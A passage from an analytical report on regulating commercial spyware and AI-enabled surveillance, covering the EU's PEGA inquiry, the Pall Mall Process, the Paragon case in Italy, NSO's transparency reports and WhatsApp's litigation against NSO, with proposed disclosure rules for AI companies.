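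The European Union has nothing like the American order, although several of its governments have used spyware on their critics. In March 2022 the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, PEGA, to investigate Pegasus and similar products. It worked until mid-2023 and got little help from the governments it was investigating.

In Poland, operators hacked the opposition senator Krzysztof Brejza while he was running his party's 2019 election campaign. After a change of government, the prosecutor general reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. A senior politician in Hungary's ruling party admitted that the state had bought Pegasus. Spain's intelligence chief told lawmakers that a judge had approved surveillance of 18 Catalan figures, which doesn't explain the targeting of most of the 65 or more known victims. Greece's government admitted that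 its intelligence service had tapped Nikos Androulakis's phone but denied using Predator on him.

The Italian case came after PEGA had finished. In June 2025 a parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite on activists who help migrants at sea, but found no evidence that they had hacked the journalist Francesco Cancellato. In both Italy and Spain, officials could point to legal approval for at least part of the surveillance, so a rule that only requires spyware use to be lawful would not have stopped that part.

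PEGA's recommendations went further. The Parliament wanted governments to use spyware only in exceptional cases, with a judge's prior approval and independent oversight, and to tell targets afterwards. It wanted governments with a record of abuse to meet a set of conditions by the end of 2023. It also asked for a common definition of national security and an EU laboratory to check people's phones for spyware.

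Few of these proposals became law. The closest is the European Media Freedom Act, which the European Commission proposed before PEGA reported and which took full effect in August 2025. It allows authorities to use spyware on journalists only when investigating serious crimes, and requires approval from a judge or another independent authority. It does not extend this protection to opposition politicians or lawyers. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and any general law on spyware would need the votes of governments that use it.

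### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France chose a voluntary approach, launching the Pall Mall Process in February 2024. It brings together governments, companies and campaigners to discuss commercial hacking, including spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in software flaws. Its second conference, in April 2025, was attended by 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). CyberScoop's *Voluntary 'Pall Mall Process' seeks to curb spyware abuses* reports that 21 states signed the resulting voluntary code.

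*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) is "voluntary and non-binding" and has no enforcement mechanism. Its signatories promise to develop policies on their own use of hacking tools and to assess vendors' respect for human rights before buying. They also support banning vendors that behave illegally. Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland were among the first to sign, but Israel, home of the best-known vendors, was not. The UK government (2025) later recorded six more supporters, including the United States and South Korea.

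Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026, and fourteen governments adopted them, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Under the guidelines, vendors should vet their customers, monitor for misuse, and halt sales and support where there is a credible risk of serious abuse, but they need only "consider" remedies for victims. The United States backed the guidelines, but human rights groups consider them inadequate, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

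These guidelines carry no penalties. Governments are supposed to put pressure on companies through purchasing and export licensing, so the outcome depends on whether an agency will reject a product it wants. No signatory is publicly known to have cancelled a purchase because of the code, but agencies seldom disclose their purchases, so a cancellation could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A regulated market or a moratorium

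Supporters of a regulated market argue that police need tools to read encrypted messages and that most countries lack the engineers to build them. The Pall Mall declaration, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), accordingly refers to a need for "legitimate and responsible" development and use. Korzak notes that any limit on sales risks dividing states into those that can build their own spyware and those that must go without. Supporters also argue that buyers who insist on standards will reward careful vendors and drive the others out of the market.

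Campaigners argue that no existing standards would protect anyone. In 2021 dozens of organisations and experts called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology. The UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression wanted a moratorium to last until international rules guaranteed compliance with human rights law. Critics of the Pall Mall code say that it never properly defines "irresponsible" use. A government can therefore sign it and still decide for itself which of its critics are security threats.

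Since the rapporteur's moratorium would end once adequate rules were in place, the two sides differ mainly over whether sales should continue in the meantime. ICE's purchase supports the campaigners' case, because the agency that wanted the tool also judged whether it was acceptable and kept its reasons secret. But a moratorium needs the consent of the governments that buy spyware, and those that ignored it could still buy from vendors that did the same. A more achievable rule would bar each agency from buying until an independent body had approved the vendor and the agency's safeguards. PEGA's conditions for governments with a record of abuse came close to this.

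### American purchases of AI surveillance

Because the 2023 order focuses on remote access, it also leaves out AI tools that only analyse existing data. The order treats software that hacks a phone to track its location as spyware, but it does not restrict buying the same phone's location from a data company.

American agencies make many such purchases. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data sold on the open market, which is how ICE can use products such as Webloc without a judge's approval. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

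ICE also buys tools to monitor social media. The news outlet The Lever reported in October 2025 that ICE had bought software from Zignal Labs through a reseller for $5.7 million. Zignal advertises that its AI analyses more than eight billion posts a day. The same month, Wired reported that ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media around the clock for people to arrest. The stated purpose is immigration enforcement, but ICE could just as easily use the software to look for people who organise protests against that enforcement.

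These purchases seem to be growing. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ICE awarded the contract in September 2026, building on one from six years earlier. In December, *ICE seeks 1,500 intelligence analysts for AI surveillance and biometric tracking* (YAC News, 2026) reported that ICE wanted 1,500 contract analysts for AI and biometric watchlisting. YAC News is a small outlet, and a request for staff is not a signed contract. If ICE did hire all 1,500, and checking each AI-produced profile took an analyst half an hour, they could check about 5.3 million profiles a year.

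Agencies have to publish inventories of their uses of AI, which gives outsiders more information than they had about spyware. But an inventory can miss what a general product does. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites an American Immigration Council finding that the Department of Homeland Security marked some AI programmes inactive in 2025 while moving their functions onto large platforms from companies such as Palantir and Clearview AI. A reader who counted only the active programmes in the inventory might conclude that surveillance had shrunk.

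### When the seller sets the limits

The United States used its purchasing power to make spyware vendors more careful, but it has used that power against an AI company that wanted stricter limits than the law requires. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

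The Pentagon argued that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Elected officials, unlike company executives, do answer to voters. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This is a practical worry because the government does buy commercial data, and an agency could use it to profile protesters without clearly breaking the law.

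OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard of lawful use. After criticism, it added contract wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with several AI companies for "lawful operational use". A White House memorandum the following month called for faster adoption of AI and closer partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

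Contract terms can protect people where the law does not, as long as somebody checks that the agency follows them. The company may be unable to do so when the agency uses its product on a classified network. Such terms also mostly protect Americans. A promise not to spy on US citizens, for example, does not protect dissidents from other countries.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU has gone further and banned some uses of AI. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. It also bans systems that use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their political opinions, and systems that rely solely on a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing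 a terrorist attack, and normally need prior approval.

| Purchase | US order of 2023 | Bans in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware that hacks a phone remotely | Barred if the agency finds significant risks | None |
| Device that copies a seized phone | Not covered | None |
| Phone locations from a data company | Not covered | None |
| Face database scraped from the internet | Not covered | Banned |
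| Live face recognition by police at a protest | Not covered | Banned, with exceptions |
| Language model that profiles critics from their posts | Not covered | None specific to it; the ban on social scoring might apply |

The EU AI Act's bans mostly concern faces, bodies and predictions of crime. They prohibit systems that infer a person's political opinions from a photograph, but may not prohibit systems that infer them from the person's posts, which usually reveal far more. The Act was largely drafted before language models became widely available, which may explain the difference.

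The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers many of the agencies most likely to watch dissidents, including the Hungarian security service when it uses its Tangles licences only for national security. Police have no such exemption. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that lets police use face recognition to identify people at banned marches, including Budapest Pride. If officers matched faces during a march, they would probably break the ban on live recognition, because identifying people for attending a Pride march is not one of the purposes the Act allows. If they compared recordings afterwards, only the Act's weaker conditions for such searches would apply.

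## Finding, notifying and publishing abuse

Rules that penalise vendors for their customers' abuses work only if somebody discovers the abuse, and governments rarely report their own. Most discoveries of spyware have come from technology companies, a few research laboratories and the targets themselves, each of which has part of the evidence. All three helped expose the use of Paragon's Graphite spyware in Italy.

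### From a tip to a named vendor

Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) describes how a collaborator told the lab about a single internet domain in 2024. The server behind it identified itself with unusual digital certificates. The researchers searched for others with the same peculiarities and found 150 related certificates. These led them to a group of Israeli internet addresses that had once displayed a page titled "Paragon", and to an early certificate bearing the name "Graphite". The evidence is circumstantial but strong, since an unrelated company would be unlikely to use both names.

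The Citizen Lab passed these details to Meta, which owns WhatsApp. WhatsApp then found and blocked a zero-click attack, and on 31 January 2025 it warned about 90 users that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. According to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*, 61 of those users were in Europe, including seven in Italy.

A threat notification shows that a company saw signs of an attack, but not that the attack succeeded. Companies differ in how much they tell people. WhatsApp named Paragon, while Apple warns of mercenary spyware without naming the vendor. In February 2024 Meta told Luca Casarini, founder of the sea rescue group Mediterranea Saving Humans, only that a "sophisticated hacker" might be interested in his Facebook account. People who receive no warning may still have been targeted, because each company sees only attacks on its own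 products. Apple warned David Yambio, an associate of Casarini's who campaigns for refugees in Libya, but WhatsApp did not.

Casarini, his colleague Giuseppe Caccia and Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, let the Citizen Lab examine their Android phones. The researchers looked for a trace they called BIGPRETZEL, which they and WhatsApp attribute to Graphite. They found it on Caccia's phone for seven dates, the last being the day WhatsApp sent its warnings, and on Casarini's phone for one. A later Citizen Lab table swaps the two men's results, apparently by mistake. The researchers found nothing on Cancellato's phone. Android records events irregularly and overwrites old records, so the absence of a trace does not rule out infection. The Citizen Lab therefore calls people "infected" only when it has forensic confirmation, and otherwise "targeted".

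Graphite is especially hard to find because it hides inside apps already on the phone. Someone examining the phone may find very little, but the app's developer may find more because the app sends it crash reports and other diagnostic data. Detection therefore depends increasingly on companies like WhatsApp, which choose how hard to look and whether to tell anyone.

iPhones provided a more direct link. After Apple sent out another round of warnings on 29 April 2025, the Citizen Lab examined the phone of a European journalist who asked to remain anonymous. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports that the phone had contacted a server matching the Paragon fingerprint. An iMessage account had delivered the attack, and the same account appeared in the records of a phone belonging to Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom.

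### Naming the operator

Spyware vendors normally give each customer its own infrastructure, so the shared iMessage account suggests that one customer targeted both journalists, but it does not identify that customer. The Citizen Lab's search for servers found suspected Paragon deployments in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. It missed Italy, whose government has admitted being a customer, so such a search can overlook an operator. A server in a country also does not show that its government hacked anyone.

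When investigators know of many victims, they can look for a government that all of them had annoyed, as Marczak did with the Saudi operator that hacked Al-Masarir. The Italian cases were too few and too mixed for this method. Sea rescue activists and Fanpage's journalists had both criticised the Italian government, but the anonymous journalist's work and nationality are unknown.

Graphite logs every use on servers at the customer's premises, and these records could settle disputes over how it was used. COPASIR, the Italian parliamentary committee, inspected the logs before finding in June 2025 that the surveillance of Casarini and Caccia was lawful. A prosecutor had approved each case, according to International IDEA (2025). The committee called WhatsApp's warning to Cancellato a "false positive". Osservatorio Nessuno (2025), an Italian digital rights group, objected that anyone with enough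 access to the servers could have altered the logs. The committee visited the agencies on 7 May, more than three months after the warnings.

Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) reports that Italian prosecutors confirmed in March 2026 that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone. The committee's explanation was therefore wrong, but the intelligence services may still not have been responsible. Somebody may have changed the logs. Another Italian agency may have hacked him, since Haaretz had reported that one of Paragon's Italian customers was a law enforcement body. A foreign government may also have done it, since COPASIR found that Paragon's contracts did not prohibit targeting Italian phone numbers.

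Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026) reports that experts examined the phones of seven people for prosecutors in Rome and Naples. The prosecutors also questioned the heads of both intelligence agencies as witnesses. Officials took almost fourteen months to confirm what WhatsApp had told Cancellato in a message. The suspects are still "persons unknown", and nobody has publicly identified the operator.

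### What exposure cost the vendors

Paragon lost its Italian contracts, but the two sides disagree about who ended them. The government first denied knowing about the affair. On 12 February 2025, a minister said Italy was a customer and the systems were still running. Two days later, the government announced that it and Paragon had jointly suspended them. COPASIR's report, as quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, states that the agencies later decided to terminate the contract. According to LaPresse (2025), Paragon said it had cancelled the contracts itself because Italy refused its help in checking Cancellato's case. Italy's intelligence coordination department replied that the check would have exposed its operations to a private company, and denied that Paragon had acted alone.

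Paragon and Italy both had reasons to give a self-serving account of how the contracts ended. Paragon was seeking American customers, and a record of dropping abusive buyers would help it win them. Italy did not want to look as if its supplier had dropped it. But in every version, the contracts ended because of the exposure. Paragon also lost two ways into phones when WhatsApp and Apple blocked the attacks. Its American business suffered less, since ICE revived its contract in August 2025.

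In Serbia, publishing evidence of abuse led a vendor to act within about two months. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) documented police and the Security Information Agency spying on activists, protesters and independent journalists. According to Amnesty International's *Serbia*, the authorities used Cellebrite's tools to extract data from phones and secretly installed NoviSpy, Serbian-made Android spyware, while the owners were in detention or at police interviews. The owners knew when officials had held their phones, which made it much easier to identify the operator than in Italy.

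In February 2025 Cellebrite announced that it had reviewed the allegations and stopped the customers concerned from using its products. Serbian agencies lost a commercial tool, but no foreign supplier could withdraw NoviSpy, and a new version appeared in the attacks that the SHARE Foundation described in September 2026. Publicity works less well against a government that writes its own spyware, because no vendor can cut it off and only the government's own reputation is at stake.

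### What vendors publish about themselves

In its first transparency report, *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), NSO Group said it had 60 customer agencies in 40 countries, about half of them intelligence services. It said it had refused around 15% of new Pegasus opportunities over the previous year on human rights grounds. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), the company put refusals at about 10% since 2021. It also counted 39 reports of misuse and 19 investigations, and said it had lost $57 million in revenue by suspending or dropping six customers.

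If that figure is accurate, exposure has cost NSO the equivalent of almost a quarter of its 2020 revenue. The company acknowledged that the vast majority of recent allegations came from outside sources, including journalists and human rights groups. NSO credited its compliance work for a fall in reports of misuse, but reports would also fall if Pegasus became harder to detect or laboratories examined fewer phones.

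NSO also writes that confidentiality prevents it from telling victims anything, or even confirming that a government is a customer, so outsiders can check almost none of these figures. WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO did test the company's claim that it does not operate Pegasus. Court documents revealed that NSO itself "installs and extracts" the data from targeted phones, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2025).

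NSO disclosed less in its January 2026 report. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* found that the report omitted the numbers of current, refused and dropped customers. The report instead highlighted NSO's participation in the Pall Mall Process, but British and French officials told The Record that they had not invited the company. Anyone could send a submission to the consultation, and a British official said that doing so was neither participation nor a sign of compliance. Later that month, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that NSO had replied to a guide for investors without answering any of the guide's due diligence questions.

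Tech Policy Press describes the report as part of an effort to appear open and cooperative in Washington, where NSO wants to get off the Entity List. The missing numbers would have helped officials judge whether the company had changed, but they might also have shown that it had not dropped any customers. Because NSO publishes voluntarily, it can stop releasing figures when they become awkward, and it doesn't have to explain why.

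### When there is no phone to examine

Profiling from public posts or purchased data infects no device, so the chain of discovery cannot start with the target.

| Evidence needed | Spyware | AI targeting tools |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Suspicious message or threat notification | Usually none for the target |
| Traces of use | Records on the target's phone | The operator's requests, on the AI company's servers or the agency's own |
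| Link to a vendor | Servers that the phone contacted | Contract, leak or account details |
| Link to an operator | Pattern of targets, customer's logs | Procurement record, leak or account details |
| Independent check | A second laboratory can examine the phone | Seldom possible |

Leaks have produced some of the most detailed evidence, including the files on Russia's Pauk project and on Geedge, but nobody can plan for them. Procurement records are a more regular source, though they depend on buyers being willing to publish them. When the Citizen Lab investigated the location tool Webloc, it sent 96 freedom of information requests to agencies in 14 European countries and to six EU bodies. Many agencies refused or did not answer. Europol, the EU's police agency, confirmed that it held relevant information but would not release it. In Britain, 39 police forces would neither confirm nor deny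 that they held any such information, and five said they had none.

The Citizen Lab confirmed one European customer, Hungary, from documents and anonymous sources that reached the journalist Szabolcs Panyi. By then, Hungarian intelligence had been using Webloc for about four years. Many more customers are known in the United States, where contracts are easier to obtain. But even a complete contract rarely reveals whose movements the agency looked up.

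Court cases can force more disclosure, as WhatsApp's suit against NSO did. But defendants have to suspect that police used a tool before they can ask for records about it. That rarely happens, and defence lawyers in Texas could not find a single mention of Tangles. People whom officials watch but do not charge have no court case in which to ask.

### AI companies as witnesses

The remaining source is the reports of AI companies, which can show why an official chose a target, as traces on a phone cannot. An operator's requests to a chatbot often reveal the reason, sometimes in the operator's own words, as when the police academy student asked for people to "control".

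The companies alone decide what to publish. OpenAI based its October 2025 case studies on a selection of the accounts it had banned, so readers cannot tell what share of the relevant cases it included or what it considered and left out. A developer has much more to lose by exposing a government that pays for its services than by exposing a Chinese police unit that broke its rules. Contracts or secrecy laws may also forbid it to report on a government customer. This may be one more reason why American and European agencies are nearly absent from these reports.

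Neither OpenAI's case studies nor Axios' account of Anthropic's September 2026 report mentions any warning to the people operators had profiled. WhatsApp could reach targets through its app and had a commercial reason to protect them, because they were its users. An AI company's user is the operator, and the target is a stranger named in a request, perhaps in a foreign script and without an address.

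Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that some operators moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans became too much trouble. A user can switch models in an afternoon, so a ban can leave the company unable to see an operation that continues elsewhere. Spyware researchers face a similar problem, because a vendor can change its servers once they publish a fingerprint. But Paragon was slow to do so, and the server that attacked the European journalist still matched the fingerprint on 12 April 2025, weeks after its publication.

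All the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which rank below its Fable and Mythos classes. Searching for abuse only on the most capable models would have missed them.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its analysis. In Italy, by contrast, the Citizen Lab, WhatsApp and the prosecutors' experts each had separate evidence, and the experts' work corrected a parliamentary committee. If Anthropic had wrongly linked an account to a Chinese agency, nobody else would be able to tell.

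### A minimum disclosure rule

A useful rule would place duties on whoever already holds the evidence. It would need at least four:

1. A company that sells governments profiling software or location data publishes each government customer, the product and any intermediary within 90 days of the sale.
2. An AI company that finds a government targeting people for their politics, religion or journalism publishes the case within 90 days of closing the accounts. It gives the country, the likely agency, what the model did and how many people the operator profiled.
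3. The AI company warns those people, directly or through an organisation they trust, unless a warning would endanger them.
4. The AI company lets an independent laboratory examine its evidence, and publishes yearly totals of the accounts it investigated and the cases it found, including those it did not describe.

Without the totals, a company that never searches for abuse would appear to have none. The rule would also need a regulator that can fine companies and approve delays, for example while police investigate. The rule could not include a general exemption for national security, because Hungary's purchase of Webloc would then have stayed secret despite the rule.

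The religious affairs operator in Anthropic's report is a good test because its targets lived in several countries. The first duty would have revealed nothing, since the operator used Claude accounts and no vendor sold it a profiling product. Anthropic has already done most of what the second duty requires, by describing the operator, the kinds of people targeted and the contents of the dossiers. It reported thousands of investigations a month but gave no total, and some of the activity was months old when the report came out in September 2026.

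Warning the targets would have made the biggest difference. Cardinals and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan are easy to reach, and they would want to know that a Chinese intelligence desk was collecting scandals about them and floor plans of religious buildings. They could have changed their security arrangements and watched for approaches based on the dossiers. Targets inside China are harder to help. A message from an American AI company could bring a visit from the police, so the company would have to pass their names to a trusted organisation or stay silent.

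The number of warnings would also be a problem. If the desk wrote 2,000 dossiers a month for six months, each on a different person, Anthropic would have 12,000 people to consider warning, compared with about 90 for WhatsApp. A model could extract the names, but many would match several people, and staff would have to decide which warnings were safe. Anthropic could start with subjects who live outside China and hold a public position. They are easy to find, but an obscure exile with relatives in China may be in more danger.

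Some would fairly object that such a search requires the company to read more of its users' conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. This is a reason to limit the duty to accounts the company has already investigated and closed, since it would be rereading material it has read before.

An independent laboratory could then have checked Anthropic's reasons for linking the accounts to the Chinese government, and the yearly totals would have shown how many such cases there were. All of this depends on the operator using a hosted model. If the desk has since moved to an open-weight model on its own computers, no company sees its requests, and its next list of cardinals will become public only if someone leaks it.

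## Lawsuits by technology companies

A technology company that finds spyware attacking its users can sue the vendor as well as warn the victims. A lawsuit can compel the vendor to hand over evidence, which a threat notification or a laboratory report can't do. WhatsApp and Apple both sued NSO in the United States. Apple dropped its case before trial. WhatsApp won, but a year later the company failed to convince the same judge that NSO was violating her order to stay off WhatsApp.

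### The 2019 attack and WhatsApp's claims

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to target about 1,400 devices, as Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*. The targets included journalists, human rights activists and dissidents, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024) describes how NSO used WhatsApp to install Pegasus. NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app and built a modified version, the WhatsApp Installation Server. This version first used WhatsApp's servers to collect information about the target's phone that an ordinary user's app can't see, such as the structure of its operating system. Then, like any user's app, it sent messages through those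 servers, but these messages led the phone to install Pegasus.

WhatsApp fixed the flaw and sued in October 2019, making four claims. Two relied on anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian equivalent. The third was breach of contract, because WhatsApp's terms of service forbid users to reverse-engineer the app or send harmful code. The fourth was trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's property. Judge Phyllis Hamilton dismissed the trespass claim in July 2020 because California's highest court had ruled that unwanted emails to a company's staff were not trespass (Berger 2026, *Litigating Commercial Spyware*). All four claims concerned harm to WhatsApp, not whether it was lawful to spy on the 1,400 people.

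NSO replied that it had acted as an agent of foreign governments and therefore shared their immunity from lawsuits. Hamilton rejected this in 2020, and the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, agreed with her in November 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023. The dispute over immunity took more than three years. Later plaintiffs should avoid most of that delay, at least in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit's decision binds the lower courts.

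### What NSO had to disclose

In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must give the other relevant evidence. NSO said that Israeli government restrictions limited what it could hand over, and offered information only about how Pegasus gets onto a phone. Hamilton ordered it to show how the whole product worked, including the code. NSO then produced code from a single server, which only Israeli citizens in Israel could view. Hamilton found this impracticable for a lawsuit in California.

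WhatsApp asked the judge to penalize NSO by ruling against it outright. She instead imposed a milder penalty, treating as proved the disputed claim that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California. This mattered because an American court needs grounds for jurisdiction over an Israeli company. The evidence showed that NSO's code had passed through Californian servers 43 times in May 2019, but NSO argued that WhatsApp's system had chosen those servers.

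Yuval Sasson, an Israeli lawyer Berger interviewed, says a vendor in this position faces an "impossible dilemma". It can reveal information that Israel classifies as secret or lose the case. The conflict is real, but if courts accepted it as an excuse, any vendor with a secretive home government could avoid American lawsuits.

NSO's witnesses nonetheless gave WhatsApp information about the company's losses and its part in operating Pegasus. In August 2024 NSO's chief executive also said the company still had ways of installing the spyware. When WhatsApp's lawyers asked the head of research whether NSO still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security, he answered, "this is our business".

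### Liability and damages

Hamilton ruled against NSO on the three remaining claims in December 2024. NSO's most serious argument was that it had taken information from people's phones, not from the WhatsApp servers it was accused of misusing. The wording of the federal law leaves room for this argument, but Hamilton did not need to settle the point because details about the phones had travelled back to NSO through WhatsApp's servers before the infection. A vendor whose method sends nothing back that way could still raise the argument. Hamilton inferred intent because NSO had redesigned Pegasus after WhatsApp closed the first security hole.

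*When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes the trial that followed, in which eight jurors decided only how much NSO should pay. On 6 May 2025 they awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 it had asked for in compensatory damages, plus $167,254,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) explains Hamilton's ruling on NSO's request to reduce the punitive damages. The Constitution forbids grossly excessive punishment, so courts look at the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Under a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision, the ratio can be up to 4 to 1 when the compensatory damages are significant and the conduct was not particularly egregious, and up to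 9 to 1 when the conduct was worse. Higher ratios require insignificant compensatory damages and "particularly egregious" conduct. NSO wanted 4 to 1, which Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, puts at $1.77 million, but Hamilton allowed 9 to 1.

| | Ratio | Punitive damages | Total with compensatory damages | Total per targeted device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
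| Jury | 376 to 1 | $167,254,000 | $167,698,719 | About $119,800 |
| Judge | 9 to 1 | $4,002,471 | $4,447,190 | About $3,200 |
| NSO's proposal | 4 to 1 | $1,778,876 | $2,223,595 | About $1,600 |

Per phone attacked, the judge's total is less than half of the $8,000 that NSO quoted in 2016 for each additional phone. The total equals about two weeks of the company's spending at the rate its executives described in 2025. A vendor that expected to pay this much for every attack could treat it as a business expense.

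Hamilton wrote that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful electronic surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious, and that a consensus might emerge later. She had kept the targets' identities and occupations out of the trial, so the jury set its award without hearing that some were journalists or activists. WhatsApp accepted the reduced sum on 31 October 2025.

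### The injunction

In the same order, Hamilton granted a permanent injunction that bars NSO from developing or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp or imitates it, from reverse-engineering the app, and from creating accounts without permission. NSO must also delete its code that depends on WhatsApp. NSO had not disputed that Pegasus still collected WhatsApp messages from infected phones, and claimed only that it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to get into them.

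Hamilton narrowed the order in three ways. It protects WhatsApp but not Facebook, Instagram or Meta's other services, because the evidence concerned only WhatsApp. It exempts NSO's foreign government customers, who were not parties to the case. She also removed a clause that would have made NSO certify its compliance, noting that she had not required this in other cases.

*NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case* (Smalley, 2025) reports NSO's warning that an injunction could "force NSO out of business". *WhatsApp disrupted spear phishing attempts, asks court to hold NSO in contempt* quotes a filing in which NSO said Pegasus accounted for all its sales in 2025. Yet operators were still infecting phones with Pegasus in Serbia in 2026, so either NSO could manage without WhatsApp or it was ignoring the order.

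NSO appealed in November 2025, and Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction in the meantime. Twelve civil rights organisations filed briefs supporting WhatsApp in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp takes NSO Group back to court for violating its spyware ban*. No news outlet appears to have reported a decision since. If NSO wins, WhatsApp could lose both the injunction and the finding of liability, which NSO is contesting.

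### The failed contempt motion

On 8 June 2026 Meta announced that it would ask Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court for breaking the injunction, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). In a statement republished in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *WhatsApp seeks contempt ruling against spyware company NSO Group*, WhatsApp said it had stopped attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links and had caught NSO creating test accounts and groups.

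The links led to websites outside WhatsApp, which made the breach harder to prove than the 2019 attack, because one of NSO's exempt customers might have sent the links. The test accounts were more useful evidence, since a vendor is more likely than a police force to test its own product.

WhatsApp's evidence on both points came from a single written statement by Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta. According to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Blaich had found 23 new accounts that had "technical and behavioral signatures" Meta associated with NSO's testing and were connected to infrastructure NSO controlled. He did not describe the signatures, because WhatsApp feared that giving details would make spyware companies harder to catch.

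Hamilton denied the motion on 16 October 2026. WhatsApp needed "clear and convincing evidence" that NSO had violated the injunction, and she wrote that it had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave about its methods. She found that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. NSO had itself lost an important point in 2024 for withholding its code.

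The original lawsuit had not forced this choice on WhatsApp to the same degree, because the company had closed the flaw before it sued and NSO already knew how its own attack worked. Violations of an injunction happen after the order, so the platform often still uses the signs that reveal them to catch the next attack. If WhatsApp recognised the test accounts by how they were registered, for example, NSO could register new ones differently once it learned this, and WhatsApp might miss them.

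Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". But a court can't simply trust the platform, because NSO could not have challenged signatures it had never seen, and a looser standard could let a large company get a smaller one punished on one employee's word.

A court-appointed expert could examine the signatures in secret and report only whether they point to NSO. The court could also restore the clause it struck out and require NSO to certify its compliance every few months, with records of its accounts and tests. A dishonest vendor might lie, but it would then be making a false statement to a court, and WhatsApp could look for evidence of that instead of reconstructing everything from its own servers.

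### Why Apple dropped its case

Apple sued NSO in November 2021 over FORCEDENTRY, a method of infecting iPhones. It alleged that NSO had created Apple accounts and used Apple's servers to attack Apple's customers. The case was then on hold until the immunity ruling in WhatsApp's lawsuit. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, and discovery began.

In September 2024, Apple asked to withdraw its lawsuit against NSO. It argued that NSO was much weaker than in 2021 and no longer a substantial threat, and that continuing could expose "vital security information". The first reason is doubtful, since NSO spent more on research in 2024 than in 2023. The second looks stronger after the contempt ruling, because Apple would have had to explain to NSO's lawyers how it detects attacks that it still has to stop.

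WhatsApp faced similar risks and continued its lawsuit. Berger suggests that the two companies may differ in their technical circumstances, strategy or litigation culture. NSO avoided a second judgment because the other plaintiff chose to protect its own secrets rather than pursue a win.

### Technology companies as regulators

Berger, a doctoral researcher at Stanford Law School, argues that large technology companies could supplement official regulation by suing vendors. Israel's export agency is part of the Defence Ministry and puts security and diplomacy ahead of human rights, whereas Meta mainly wants to keep its users' trust. A vendor can move to Cyprus to escape a licensing authority, but a technology company can still sue it in California if its attack passes through servers there.

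Technology companies also have advantages over victims as plaintiffs. American courts have generally told foreign victims to sue elsewhere, most recently Salvadoran journalists whose case a court in California dismissed in September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. Victims rarely know which servers an attack used, while the platform has the records. Berger adds that a victim wants redress for one attack, but a company expecting many more has reason to seek a precedent and is less likely to accept a secret settlement.

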